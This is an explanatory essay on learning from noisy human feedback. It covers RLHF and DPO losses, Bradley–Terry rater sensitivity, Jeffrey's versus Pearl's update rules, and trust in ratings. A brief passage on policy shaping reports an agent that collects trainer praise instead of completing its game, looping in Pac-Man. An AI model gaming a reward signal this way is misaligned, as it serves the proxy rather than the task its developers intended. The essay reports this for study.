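# Learning from Noisy Human Feedback as Soft Evidence

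## What human feedback is and how a learner can update on it

In machine learning, human feedback is information from people about how well an AI system has done, which developers use to train the system. Much of it comes in small judgements. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey of the field, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's preferences among language models' answers. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was and got two answers. Answer A, from GPT-4, named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so the latest sources are worth checking. Answer B, from Flan-T5-XXL, was just "Jacob Zuma". The rater (a person who judges an AI system's output) chose A.

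The only thing the learner, meaning the algorithm that uses the rating, can treat as certain is that this rater chose A on this occasion. An observation treated as certainly true is called hard evidence. The choice is soft evidence that A is the better answer, because it supports that proposition without making it certain. The rater may have known that Zuma had left office, or may have liked the longer answer or clicked without reading. How much support the choice gives depends on how raters come to choose as they do, which the learner cannot observe.

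### Forms of feedback

The South African example is a comparison. Raters can also score a single answer, say from 1 to 5, or give it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that a rater who judges one output alone has nothing to measure it against and has to keep a consistent standard from one item to the next. In a comparison, the rater can measure each answer against the other. Ranking many answers at once yields more information but is harder.

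Comparisons can also be graded, commonly on a scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that shares its title with the survey, developers usually discard the grades and reduce each graded comparison to one "chosen" and one "rejected" text. Meta's Llama 2 used the strength of the preference as a margin in its training loss, but the team dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. Lambert also warns against reading too much into the word "chosen", which means only that the text was judged better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

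These formats are in current use. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning and notes that chats users report through the thumbs buttons may be used in training. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extends the idea of feedback to physical actions. It treats even pushing a robot away or switching it off as a choice that reveals something about what the robot ought to be doing.

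### From a rating to a trained system

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns ratings into behaviour by way of a second model. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks the process into four steps: raters rank outputs, developers aggregate the rankings where several people judged the same output, they train a reward model on the result, and they use that model to fine-tune the language model. The reward model is usually a language model whose final layer now produces a single number, $r(x,y)$, as the score of answer $y$ to question $x$. For a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, training minimises

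$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

which pushes the chosen answer's score up relative to the other's. Only the difference matters: adding 10 to both scores leaves the loss unchanged. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty of strength $\tau$ keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement and a system that drifts too far may find answers that score well and are bad. Lambert describes RLHF as now one part of a longer process, alongside training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result.

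Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same objective, reward minus the penalty for drift, and note that its best solution has a known form. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, the optimal model gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$. Solving for the reward gives

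$$r(x,y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \tau \log Z(x).$$

The last term depends on the question alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from that of another. What remains goes straight into the loss above:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\tau \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

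(The DPO literature writes β for $\tau$, but β means something else below.) Each training step makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less so, and the step is largest for pairs that the model currently orders opposite to the label. This is sensible when the label is right, but a wrong label causes the largest steps when the model already had the pair in the correct order.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

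Neither loss mentions belief or evidence. To see what a rating is worth as evidence, it helps to start from Bayes' rule, and the handiest version uses odds. The odds of a hypothesis $H$ are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets it out, on observing $E$ one multiplies the odds by a single factor:

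$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}.$$

The factor on the right is the likelihood ratio. For a medical test, it is the rate of positive results among the sick divided by the rate among the healthy. For a rating, it is the probability that the rater chooses A if A is better, divided by the probability that the rater chooses A if A is worse.

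A rater's reliability is the probability that their judgment is correct. If a rater is 80% reliable whether A or B is the better answer, their vote for A has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4. A learner that starts at even odds moves to 4 to 1 in favor of A, a probability of 0.8. A learner that starts at 1 to 4 moves only to even odds. A reliability of 80% therefore shouldn't be read as an 80% chance that A is better, because that chance also depends on the learner's prior odds.

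A second rater of the same quality multiplies the odds by 4 again, which takes the undecided learner to 16 to 1, or a probability of about 0.94. This assumes that the two raters err independently. If the second rater always repeats the first one's mistakes, for example because both judge by length, the first vote already determines the second. The second vote then has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

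So far, the learner has been certain of $E$, the vote itself. Jeffrey's and Pearl's rules cover cases where the observation is also uncertain.

### The Bradley–Terry model and the sensitivity β

A flat 80% is crude. Nearly everyone can reject gibberish, while two good answers that differ by a comma may get a coin toss. The standard way to build this in is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance of a preference depend on the gap between the two rewards:

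$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_A - r_B)\big).$$

Here β measures how closely the rater's choices follow the rewards. Many papers call it the "rationality" of the rater, which is a loaded name for a noise setting; "sensitivity" is more neutral. The model gives these probabilities that the rater prefers A:

| β | A better by 0.2 | A better by 1 | A better by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
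| 0.1 | 0.505 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.88 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |

When β is 0, the rater chooses at random, regardless of the rewards. As β grows without limit, the probability that the rater picks the answer with the higher reward approaches 1, however small the gap. The reward-model loss above uses this model with β set to 1, and training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

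Suppose the learner is weighing two hypotheses, that A is better by an amount $d$ and that B is better by the same amount. By Bayes' rule, a vote for A multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis over the second by the likelihood ratio $\sigma(\beta d)/\sigma(-\beta d)$, which simplifies to $e^{\beta d}$. So β sets the strength of the evidence. At β = 0 the ratio is 1, and the learner should ignore the vote. At β = 10 and $d$ = 1 the ratio is about 22,000, so a single vote is nearly conclusive.

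That makes overestimating β dangerous. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) proves that when a person makes a mistake, the probability the model assigns to that choice under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. In the bottom row of the table, with a gap of 1, a mistake has a probability of about 0.00005. A learner that sees one will reject the true reward rather than treat the choice as a mistake. Underestimating β does less harm, since it mainly leaves the learner less certain than it could have been.

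### Four ways a rating can mislead

The simplest kind of noise is random error, as when a rater means to choose A but selects B by accident. These mistakes are independent of each other, so they average out over many ratings, and β describes them reasonably well.

Shared bias is an error that pushes many ratings in the same direction. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a famous puzzle about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. People must decide whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

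No positive β can reproduce a majority vote for the worse answer. Under Bradley–Terry, the better answer always gets more than half the votes in the long run, so a learner that assumes this model will treat the majority's choice as the better answer. If 80 of 100 raters choose the impossible description, the best fit with β at 1 scores that description $\ln 4$, about 1.4, above the other, and ten thousand more votes with the same split only make the learner more confident. Horter and colleagues propose lowering β for each comparison that looks biased. This reduces the influence of biased votes but cannot reverse them, because even at a β of 0 the learner only ignores the vote.

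A careful, unbiased rater may still lack information. Someone who compares two summaries of a contract without seeing the contract can judge little beyond how well they read. If one summary leaves out the penalty clause, taking more care or adding more raters won't reveal the omission unless the raters can see the contract.

Sometimes there is no single right answer. Lambert gives the example of a person who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One reply briskly tells them to practise, sleep and stop overthinking, while the other begins with sympathy. Two raters can disagree about these replies without either being mistaken. In that case a rater's "reliability" is undefined, because there is no truth for the ratings to match. An average over raters is still meaningful, but it describes a population's tastes. Liu and colleagues argue that the statistician's main problem here is deciding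 whether to estimate an average preference, a subgroup's, or each person's own. Coyne takes up a philosophical dispute over whether such a rating is evidence at all or an exercise of authority.

### What to take as given and what to infer

Suppose 70 of 100 raters choose A over B. Perhaps they all want the same thing, A is slightly better, and 30 of them chose B by mistake. Perhaps 70 prefer warmth, 30 prefer brevity, and nobody made a mistake. Or B may be better, and 70 raters were misled in the same way. The learner cannot distinguish these cases from the counts alone.

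The same ambiguity appears in the algebra. Reversing the sign of every reward and of β leaves the product $\beta(r_A - r_B)$ unchanged, so the probability of every choice is unchanged too. The data therefore can't distinguish raters who tend to choose well under one set of rewards from raters who tend to choose badly under the opposite set. Requiring β to be positive removes the ambiguity, but only by assuming, without evidence from the ratings, that raters do better than chance. Doubling β while halving every reward also leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. For a single pool of raters, β just sets the units of reward, which is why so much work can leave it out. It matters when some raters are more sensitive than others, or when the learner has prior beliefs about how large the rewards are.

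So any method of learning from ratings has to take some things as given to infer the rest. Ghosal and colleagues first have people give feedback according to a reward function the learner already knows, which lets it infer β. The learner then uses that β to infer rewards it does not know. This assumes that people are about as sensitive in the second stage as in the first.

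## Jeffrey's and Pearl's rules for an uncertain observation

A piece of cloth seen by candlelight looks green but could be blue. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced this case in 1965, and it remains the standard example of what Munk, Mead and Wood (2022), in *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators*, call uncertain evidence. Bayes' rule needs a proposition that the observer now knows to be true, and here there doesn't seem to be one. She has not learned that the cloth is green, and she can't describe how it looked precisely enough to say how probable that look was. She can only say that she was 40% sure of green before the glimpse and is 70% sure now.

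Jeffrey's rule takes the 70% as its input. Let $E_1, \dots, E_n$ be possibilities of which exactly one is true (a partition), and let $q_i$ be the new probability of $E_i$. Then for any other proposition $X$,

$$P_{\text{new}}(X) = \sum_i q_i \, P(X \mid E_i).$$

Suppose the observer thinks that green cloth has a 10% chance of fading in the wash and blue cloth a 50% chance. Before the glimpse, her probability that this cloth will fade was 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.34, and afterwards it is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.22. The rule assumes that she learned only about the colour from the glimpse, so her probability of fading given green is still 10%. Philosophers call this assumption rigidity. Schwarz (2013), in *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning*, points out that the formula follows from the probability calculus once one grants rigidity and the new probabilities. Justifying those two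 inputs is harder.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, proposed a different input in 1988. Pearl's rule adds an imaginary piece of evidence, hence the name "virtual evidence", whose probability depends only on which $E_i$ is true. The observer supplies numbers $\lambda_i$ in proportion to how probable that evidence is under each possibility:

$$P_{\text{new}}(X) = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i \, P(X, E_i)}{\sum_j \lambda_j \, P(E_j)}.$$

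With two possibilities, this multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio $\lambda = \lambda_1/\lambda_2$. Only the ratio matters, so we don't need the absolute probability of the glimpse.

Either rule can imitate the other. If $p$ is the old probability and $q$ the new one, Jeffrey's rule has the same effect as Pearl's with

$$\lambda = \frac{q/(1-q)}{p/(1-p)}.$$

For the cloth this is (0.7/0.3)/(0.4/0.6) = 3.5. Conversely, a ratio of $\lambda$ has the same effect as setting the probability to $\lambda p/(\lambda p + 1 - p)$. Munk and colleagues credit the general formula for Pearl's rule to a 2005 paper by Chan and Darwiche. According to a passage that Jacobs (2018) quotes in *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*, Chan and Darwiche distinguish the rules by what the observer has to specify. Under Jeffrey's rule she specifies her final belief, which already combines the strength of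 the evidence with her earlier opinion, while under Pearl's she specifies only the strength of the evidence.

### Two meanings of "80% right"

Now let the uncertain proposition be that answer A is better than answer B. The learner starts at 0.6, and a rater who is right 80% of the time votes for A. Under Pearl's rule the vote has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the odds go from 1.5 to 6 and the probability to 0.857. Under Jeffrey's rule, with 0.8 as the target, the probability becomes 0.8. The gap looks small, but it depends heavily on where the learner starts:

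| Prior that A is better | Pearl's rule, ratio 4 | Jeffrey's rule, target 0.8 | Likelihood ratio implied by Jeffrey's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 0.857 | 0.80 | 2.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.44 |

The two rules agree when the learner starts at even odds. In the bottom row, Jeffrey's rule makes the learner less sure of A because a fairly good rater voted for A. The same problem occurs with a rater who votes by tossing a coin. The target is then 0.5, so Jeffrey's rule lowers the learner's probability of A from 0.6 to 0.5, while Pearl's rule uses a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves it at 0.6.

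This is more a misuse of the number than a flaw in Jeffrey's rule. A reliability of 80% does not mean there is an 80% chance that A is better. According to Munk and colleagues, Pearl's rule takes the probability of the evidence given the truth, while Jeffrey's takes the probability of the truth given the evidence.

They also give a condition for Jeffrey's rule to be consistent with the learner's existing model. Given the learner's prior, there must be a possible rater whose votes would justify the targets. For example, suppose the target probability that A is better is 0.8 after a vote for A and 0.2 after a vote for B. With a prior of 0.6, the rater would have to vote correctly 89% of the time when A is better and 67% of the time when B is. With a prior of 0.9, no such rater exists, because either vote would lower the learner's probability, and the learner could predict the drop before anyone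 voted.

If the rater is 80% accurate whichever answer is better, the learner in the running example should expect a vote for A with probability 0.56. Pearl's rule then gives 0.857 after a vote for A and 0.273 after a vote for B, which average to 0.6, the prior. Jeffrey's targets average to 0.536. The learner has no new evidence against A before the vote, so it should not expect its confidence in A to fall.

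Jeffrey's rule is right when the reported probability is meant to replace the learner's own. Jacobs cites a design for several cooperating programs in which each one explicitly adopts another's belief about a shared variable. The rule also fits a senior reviewer who has seen everything the learner has seen and says "all things considered, 80%". Multiplying that 80% into the learner's prior would count the shared evidence twice. A click on A doesn't report an all-things-considered probability, and I know of no reason to treat the rater's accuracy as the probability the learner should end up with.

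### Repetition, order and copies

Suppose a second, equally reliable rater independently votes for A. Pearl's rule multiplies the odds by 4 again, which gives odds of 24 and a probability of 0.96. Jeffrey's rule sets the probability to 0.8 again, so it stays the same no matter how many such votes follow.

The order of the inputs also matters under Jeffrey's rule. Suppose one rater is 80% accurate, another is 70% accurate, and both vote for A. The learner's final probability for A is 0.7 if the weaker rater comes last and 0.8 if the stronger one does, because each new target overwrites the previous one. Under Pearl's rule, the odds of A are 1.5 × 4 × 2.33 = 14 in either order, which is a probability of 0.93.

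Overwriting is less obvious when the inputs concern different propositions. Suppose a learner is 50% sure that an answer is accurate and 50% sure that it is complete, and each has an 80% chance of being true if the other is. A Jeffrey update that sets "complete" to 0.6 also raises "accurate" to 0.56. Setting "accurate" to 0.6 then raises it by only 0.04, and raises "complete" to 0.623. The opposite order gives 0.623 for "accurate" and 0.6 for "complete". Pearl's rule with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for each input gives 0.656 for both, in either order.

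A theorem by Wagner, which Schwarz reports, explains the pattern. Under weak conditions, Jeffrey updates on two different partitions give the same result in either order exactly when each update multiplies the odds by the same factor whether it comes first or second. Here the update on "accurate" has a factor of 1.5 if it comes first and about 1.18 if it comes second. Pearl's rule uses a fixed factor, so order has no effect. Jacobs suggests that sensitivity to order could be a virtue in a model of human thinking, since people are sensitive to it. That sensitivity seems to have no benefit for a training set that developers shuffle before use.

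Pearl's rule also has a weakness, because it counts every vote it receives as new evidence. If a software fault stores one vote twice, the learner moves to a probability of 0.96 after a single click. The second row should have a ratio of 1, like the vote of a rater who always repeats another's. If a rater copies only some of the time, the ratio should be between 1 and the ratio for an independent vote. For example, if the second rater copies the first half the time and judges independently otherwise, the chance of a second vote for A is 0.9 if A is better and 0.6 if it isn't. The ratio is 1.5, so the odds go from 6 to 9 and the probability is 0.9.

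Jeffrey's rule gets the exact copy right only by coincidence, since it would also have stayed at 0.8 for an independent rating. Neither rule can distinguish the two cases, because the belief before the second vote is a single number that doesn't record the evidence behind it. Schwarz illustrates this with an example of Garber's. A glimpse of a cloth in dim light raises someone's probability of green from 0.2 to 0.4, and a moment later they have an identical glimpse, which should make almost no difference. If each glimpse carried a fixed likelihood ratio, the second would raise the probability to 0.64 and a third to 0.83. But "0.4" doesn't record whether they have already had this glimpse. To avoid double counting, a learner has to store where its evidence came from as well as its current belief.

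### Medical tests, read in the dark and repeated

So far the 80% has applied directly to the proposition of interest. Often it applies instead to an observation that bears on the proposition, and then the rules can diverge much further. In Jacobs's example, 1% of people have a disease, and a test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. Someone reads the result in poor light and is 80% sure that it was positive. Jeffrey's rule gives a weight of 0.8 to the probability of disease after a positive result (15%) and 0.2 to the probability after a negative one (0.1%). The weighted average is 12%, compared with 3% under Pearl's rule.

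Before anyone looked, a positive result had a probability of about 6%. Jeffrey's rule raises that to 80%, which requires a likelihood ratio of about 64. Pearl's rule treats the look at the paper as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the probability only to 20%. Jacobs describes Jeffrey's rule as correcting one's beliefs to fit a new state of affairs and Pearl's as improving them with extra information, but concedes that this guidance is vague. I think the distinction from the last section is better guidance, because it makes the reader's 80% a target if it already takes into account how rare positives are and a likelihood if it describes how well the reader can see.

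Jacobs (2024), in *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data*, considers repeated evidence. In this example, the disease affects 5% of people, and the test is positive for 90% of the ill and 40% of the healthy. Three tests give two positives and one negative. Jacobs asked about a hundred academic colleagues in AI and medical statistics how likely that outcome was, what the probability of disease was after it, and how likely the same outcome would be again, starting from the new probability. He deliberately did not specify whether all three tests were on the same person, and asked respondents to choose an interpretation and state it.

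Seventeen people replied. To find the likelihood of the outcome, people in AI mostly treated the tests as repeated on one patient, which gives 0.286 and which Jacobs labels Pearl's approach. People in medical statistics mostly treated each test as being on a new person from the population, which gives 0.312 and which Jacobs labels Jeffrey's. For the probability of disease, several used Pearl's update, which gives 4.3%. Nobody used the update that Jacobs associates with Jeffrey, which gives 7.3%. Three of the statisticians combined Jeffrey's likelihood with Pearl's update. Oddly, as Jacobs shows, learning from the outcome then lowers its likelihood from 0.312 to 0.308.

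"Jeffrey's update" here means updating separately on each result and averaging, with weights of two thirds for positive and one third for negative. Jacobs argues informally that its answer makes more sense, because two positives out of three is more than the expected rate of 42.5%, so the probability of disease ought to rise above 5%. I don't find this convincing for a single patient. Two positives and a negative have a probability of 0.243 if the patient is ill and 0.288 if the patient is healthy, because an ill patient would rarely test negative, so the results together are weak evidence of health. Jacobs interprets the averaging method as suited to an epidemiologist and the multiplying method as suited to a clinician.

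A survey that asks seventeen people an intentionally ambiguous question shows how easily experts fill in a missing assumption in different ways, but it can't show that they disagree about a rule. With ratings, the missing assumption is whether the votes concern one pair of answers or many. If three raters judge the same pair and vote A, A, B, multiplying gives odds of 1.5 × 4 × 4 ÷ 4 = 6, or a probability of 0.857. Averaging the separate updates gives 0.66. It would give the same result for a vote of 200 to 100, because it uses only the proportions.

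### How much a misreading costs

Munk and colleagues measured how far the answer moves when someone interprets a stated uncertainty in the wrong way. In three experiments, they defined Jeffrey's rule as correct and compared it with Pearl's rule and with a newer method, distributional evidence, which treats the whole reported distribution as the observation. This design can't show which rule is better in general.

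One experiment used bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, for which the answers have exact formulas. The learner estimates a quantity $x$ from a noisy measurement whose value is itself uncertain. In one setting, the prior for $x$ had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the evidence put the measurement at 2, give or take 1. The new estimate of $x$ was about 1.92 under Jeffrey's rule and about 1.48 under Pearl's. In the other setting, the prior was much vaguer, with a standard deviation of 5, and the evidence was sharper. All three methods then gave practically the same answer. As in the even-odds row of the table above, when the learner has little prior opinion, it hardly matters whether the evidence replaces that opinion or combines with it.

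Another experiment had a student estimate gravity by dropping a ball one metre and timing it at 0.43 seconds, with an error of 0.03 seconds to allow for clumsy use of the stopwatch. Jeffrey's and Pearl's rules gave somewhat different answers, but both comfortably included the true value of 9.81 m/s². Distributional evidence gave an overconfident answer that practically ruled that value out. The last experiment simulated a planet passing in front of its star seven times. The three methods agreed on three properties of the orbit, but Jeffrey's rule gave a clearly different period from the other two. So the choice of rule can matter for one quantity or dataset even when it doesn't for another.

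### Discoveries that should undo a rating

Konek's *The Art of Learning* describes someone whose left arm starts to tingle and who fears a heart attack. A stranger then points out that they have been leaning on that elbow for an hour. Before the tingling, this fact would have been irrelevant to whether they were having a heart attack. Afterwards, it should remove most of the fear because it offers another explanation for the tingling. Philosophers call such a discovery an undercutting defeater because it weakens the link between the evidence and the conclusion without being evidence against the conclusion itself.

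The philosopher Jonathan Weisberg argued that Jeffrey's rule cannot accommodate this. Konek gives a short proof. Let $H$ be the heart attack and $L$ the leaning. If they are initially independent, then $P(L\mid H) = P(L\mid \neg H)$. Rigidity keeps both probabilities fixed when the tingling raises the probability of $H$, so they remain equal. $L$ therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and learning it leaves the probability of $H$ at its raised value. Pearl's rule has the same problem if one applies its ratio to $H$ alone, because it too leaves everything conditional on $H$ unchanged.

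Suppose a vote for A raises the learner's probability that A is better from 0.6 to 0.857, and the rater then turns out to have clicked at random. The probability should return to 0.6, but it will stay at 0.857 if the learner's only update was to multiply the odds for "A is better" by 4.

Schwarz replies that Weisberg chose the wrong partition. In the cloth case, bad lighting was irrelevant to the colour before the glimpse and highly relevant after it, so the probabilities conditional on colour did change and Jeffrey's rule never applied to colour alone. The partition has to include the lighting as well. For the rating, that means tracking whether the rater read the answers. Say that 10% of votes are random clicks, whichever answer is better, and that raters who do read are right 83.3% of the time, which keeps the overall accuracy at 80%:

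| Possibility | Prior | Chance of a vote for A | After the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better, rater read | 0.54 | 0.833 | 0.804 |
| A better, random click | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.054 |
| B better, rater read | 0.36 | 0.167 | 0.107 |
| B better, random click | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.036 |

The two rows where A is better still add up to 0.857. But if the learner finds out that the click was random, only the second and fourth rows remain, and the probability that A is better returns to its value before the rating, 0.054/(0.054 + 0.036) = 0.6, as it should.

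The reply works, but Schwarz admits that the partition must cover everything that might later discredit the observation, including the lighting, the observer's eyesight, and whether they were dreaming. Jeffrey's rule was attractive because it seemed to spare people from describing their evidence in impossible detail, but the finer partition requires much of that detail after all. A learner with a small set of hypotheses may have no suitable partition.

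Under Konek's alternative rule, J-Kon, the learner has an experience and estimates how likely that experience was in each possible state of the world. The learner then multiplies each state's prior by that estimate and rescales the results to sum to 1. This resembles Bayes' rule, but the learner doesn't need an opinion about the experience beforehand, because it can make the estimates once it knows what the experience was like. J-Kon also lets a learner distrust its first reaction. In one example, a pathologist looks at a tumour sample and her confidence in three diagnoses shifts from 50%, 25% and 25% to 33%, 17% and 50%. If she thinks the first diagnosis produces this kind of impression more often than her reaction implies, J-Kon can give her 50%, 12.5% and 37.5% instead.

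Jeffrey's rule is a shortcut to J-Kon's answer, but only when two conditions hold. The chance of the experience must be the same in every state within a cell of the partition, which fails whenever there is an undercutting defeater. The shift in odds between cells must also match the ratio of those chances. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, also gives up rigidity, for cases in which someone learns that a proposition is true and at the same time changes their mind about what makes it true. A learner might become surer that A is better while coming to think that its advantage is politeness rather than accuracy.

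### Is "the rater voted for A" enough?

The table of random clicks uses ordinary Bayes' rule, without Jeffrey's rule, Pearl's rule or J-Kon. Its third column gives the probability of a vote for A in each case, and its last column gives the result of conditioning on that vote. One could therefore object that soft evidence is unnecessary, because even a learner that is unsure whether A is better can be certain that the database records a vote for A, and can condition on that record.

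Conditioning on the report is correct when the learner knows how probable the report is under each hypothesis, and it gives the same number as Pearl's rule. The probability that A is better and the rater votes for it is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the probability of a vote for A is 0.56, so the probability that A is better given the vote is 0.48/0.56 = 0.857. In general, Pearl's rule matches conditioning on the report whenever its ratio is the report's actual likelihood ratio, given whatever the learner has already taken into account. The two methods will also agree after later discoveries only if the partition includes everything else that affects the report.

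An uncertain report doesn't defeat the objection either, because the learner can always condition on a record of the report instead. Suppose the rater votes aloud and speech software transcribes the vote, with 90% accuracy for either word. The learner can't be sure that the rater said "A", but it can be sure that the transcript reads "A". The chance of that transcript is 0.74 if A is better and 0.26 if B is, which gives a ratio of about 2.85 and a probability of 0.81 that A is better. Pearl's rule gives the same 0.81 if the transcript is treated as 9-to-1 evidence that the rater said "A". Jeffrey's rule gives 0.80 if the probability that the rater said "A" is set to 90%.

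Jeffrey denied that the retreat ever ends in certainty. In a brain, at least, every stage of processing is noisy and its output is uncertain. Schwarz similarly points out that the standard picture assumes an agent that is sure to update on $E$ if $E$ is true and sure not to if $E$ is false. No physical system is quite like that, and small failures can matter. In Konek's example, a nervous patient reads a medical result as positive. Only about 5% of results are positive, so if there is just a 1% chance of misreading a negative result as positive, her probability that the result really was positive should be 84%.

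This worry is minor for a stored click, because engineers can check the file for corruption and the learner can reasonably take its contents as given. The better argument for soft evidence is about the likelihoods. To condition on the report, the learner needs a model of how reports arise, including factors such as fatigue and misread instructions. If its hypotheses don't include the true process, being certain of the report guarantees very little. Often the developers have no such model, just a judgement that this sort of vote deserves a likelihood ratio of about 4. Using that ratio can be called "conditioning on the report", but the ratio still comes from outside the model and is no better supported under that name.

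Beliefs can also change without a new report. A program that runs a quick test on a large number may become 99% sure that the number is prime just by computing, without new data from the world. Standard Bayesian theory has no natural place for this change, because it assumes that the logical consequences of one's beliefs are already known. Jeffrey's broader view, which he called radical probabilism, allows it. The example is a good argument against the claim that all learning is conditioning on observations known with certainty, but it has little bearing on a rater's click.

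For ratings, then, it is better to store the certain report, and a likelihood ratio is often the best available way to use it. A learner can revise the ratio when it learns more if it has kept the vote, the rater's identity and the time, but not if it has kept only "0.857".

### Trust in an observation

Neither rule isolates the learner's confidence in an observation, or trust, which is how far the observation should change the learner's beliefs. *Learning with Confidence* (Richardson, 2025) separates trust from how probable a statement is. When an unreliable source repeats something the learner already believes, the statement has a high probability but the source gets little trust. The simplest way to express partial trust $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is to set the new belief to $(1-\alpha)$ times the old one plus $\alpha$ times the belief after a full update.

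Jeffrey's rule can be seen as a full-trust update, even though its input is a probability. It replaces the earlier probability of 0.6 with the target of 0.8, so repeating it has no effect. A learner that trusts the target halfway would move from 0.6 to 0.7, then to 0.75 on a repeat, and so on towards 0.8. The uncertainty expressed by the target (0.8 rather than 1) is separate from the learner's uncertainty about whether to believe the target.

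Richardson proves that Bayesian updates, when every likelihood is positive, belong to a family in which trust acts as an exponent on the likelihood. At half trust, a likelihood ratio of 4 becomes $4^{1/2} = 2$, and the running example moves to odds of 3, or a probability of 0.75. Under the Bradley–Terry model the ratio is $e^{\beta d}$, so halving the trust has the same effect as halving the rater's sensitivity β, and we can't tell from the learner's beliefs alone which of the two a developer intended.

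Training a neural network also involves trust, though usually nobody chooses it deliberately. Each small adjustment of the weights is a low-trust update, and Richardson treats the number of adjustments on an example as a measure of the trust placed in it. If a reward model with enough capacity is trained repeatedly on one comparison, the loss keeps pushing the two scores apart, and the predicted chance of that preference approaches 1. This happens whether the rater was 80% or 99% accurate. A duplicate in the dataset has the same effect as extra passes. Richardson notes that developers often don't intend this, which is one reason to remove duplicates.

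Richardson distinguishes trust from agreement between raters, which is a natural guide to trust but is itself a statistical fact about how observations vary. The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity from noisy readings, also separates trust from the noise in the readings. If the learner's estimate has variance $v$ and the reading has noise variance $r^2$, the learner should move a fraction $v/(v+r^2)$ of the way towards the reading. Suppose a learner estimates an answer's quality at 6 with a variance of 1, and a rater whose scores have a noise variance of 3 gives it an 8. The learner should move a quarter of the way, to 6.5. The variance of 1 describes the learner's current belief, the noise variance of 3 describes the rater, and the quarter is the learner's trust.

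That formula assumes that the noise is independent and centred on the truth. Where this assumption fails, accuracy may not even be the right guide to how much the learner should trust the data. Richardson gives the example of a system that screens job applications and is trained on a company's past hiring decisions. The records may be perfectly accurate about whom the company hired, but the learner should still give them little trust if the aim is to make hiring less discriminatory. Measuring the noise in the records would not reveal this. Richardson leaves open how to set the level of trust in general.

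## Policy shaping with one trainer of known error rate

Deciding how far to trust feedback is easy when one person gives all of it and the learner knows how often that person is right. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) designed an algorithm called Advise for this case in *Policy Shaping*. The learner, or agent, was a program that played a small video game one move at a time. A person, the trainer, watched it play and could call each move "right" or "wrong".

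Earlier methods mostly converted these words into points, such as +1 and −1, and added them to the game's score. An agent that maximises the total may then collect praise instead of finishing the game. Griffith and colleagues found that such an agent could get stuck in a loop when feedback was sparse or unreliable. In Pac-Man, it moved back and forth between two neighbouring squares until the ghost arrived. Advise treats a label only as evidence about which move is best, so repeated praise increases the agent's confidence in a move without increasing the move's value.

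### From labels to a probability

Let $C$ be the trainer's reliability, and suppose a move has received $m$ "right" labels and $n$ "wrong" ones. If the move is the best one, the probability of these labels is proportional to $C^m(1-C)^n$. If it isn't, the probability is proportional to $C^n(1-C)^m$. Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of $(C/(1-C))^{\Delta}$, where $\Delta = m-n$ is the surplus of "right" labels. A learner that starts at even odds therefore ends with

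$$P(\text{move is best}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}.$$

By Pearl's rule, each "right" multiplies the odds that the action is right by $C/(1-C)$, and each "wrong" divides them by the same number. With $C$ = 0.8 the ratio is 4, so three more "right" than "wrong" labels take even odds to 64 to 1, a probability of 0.985.

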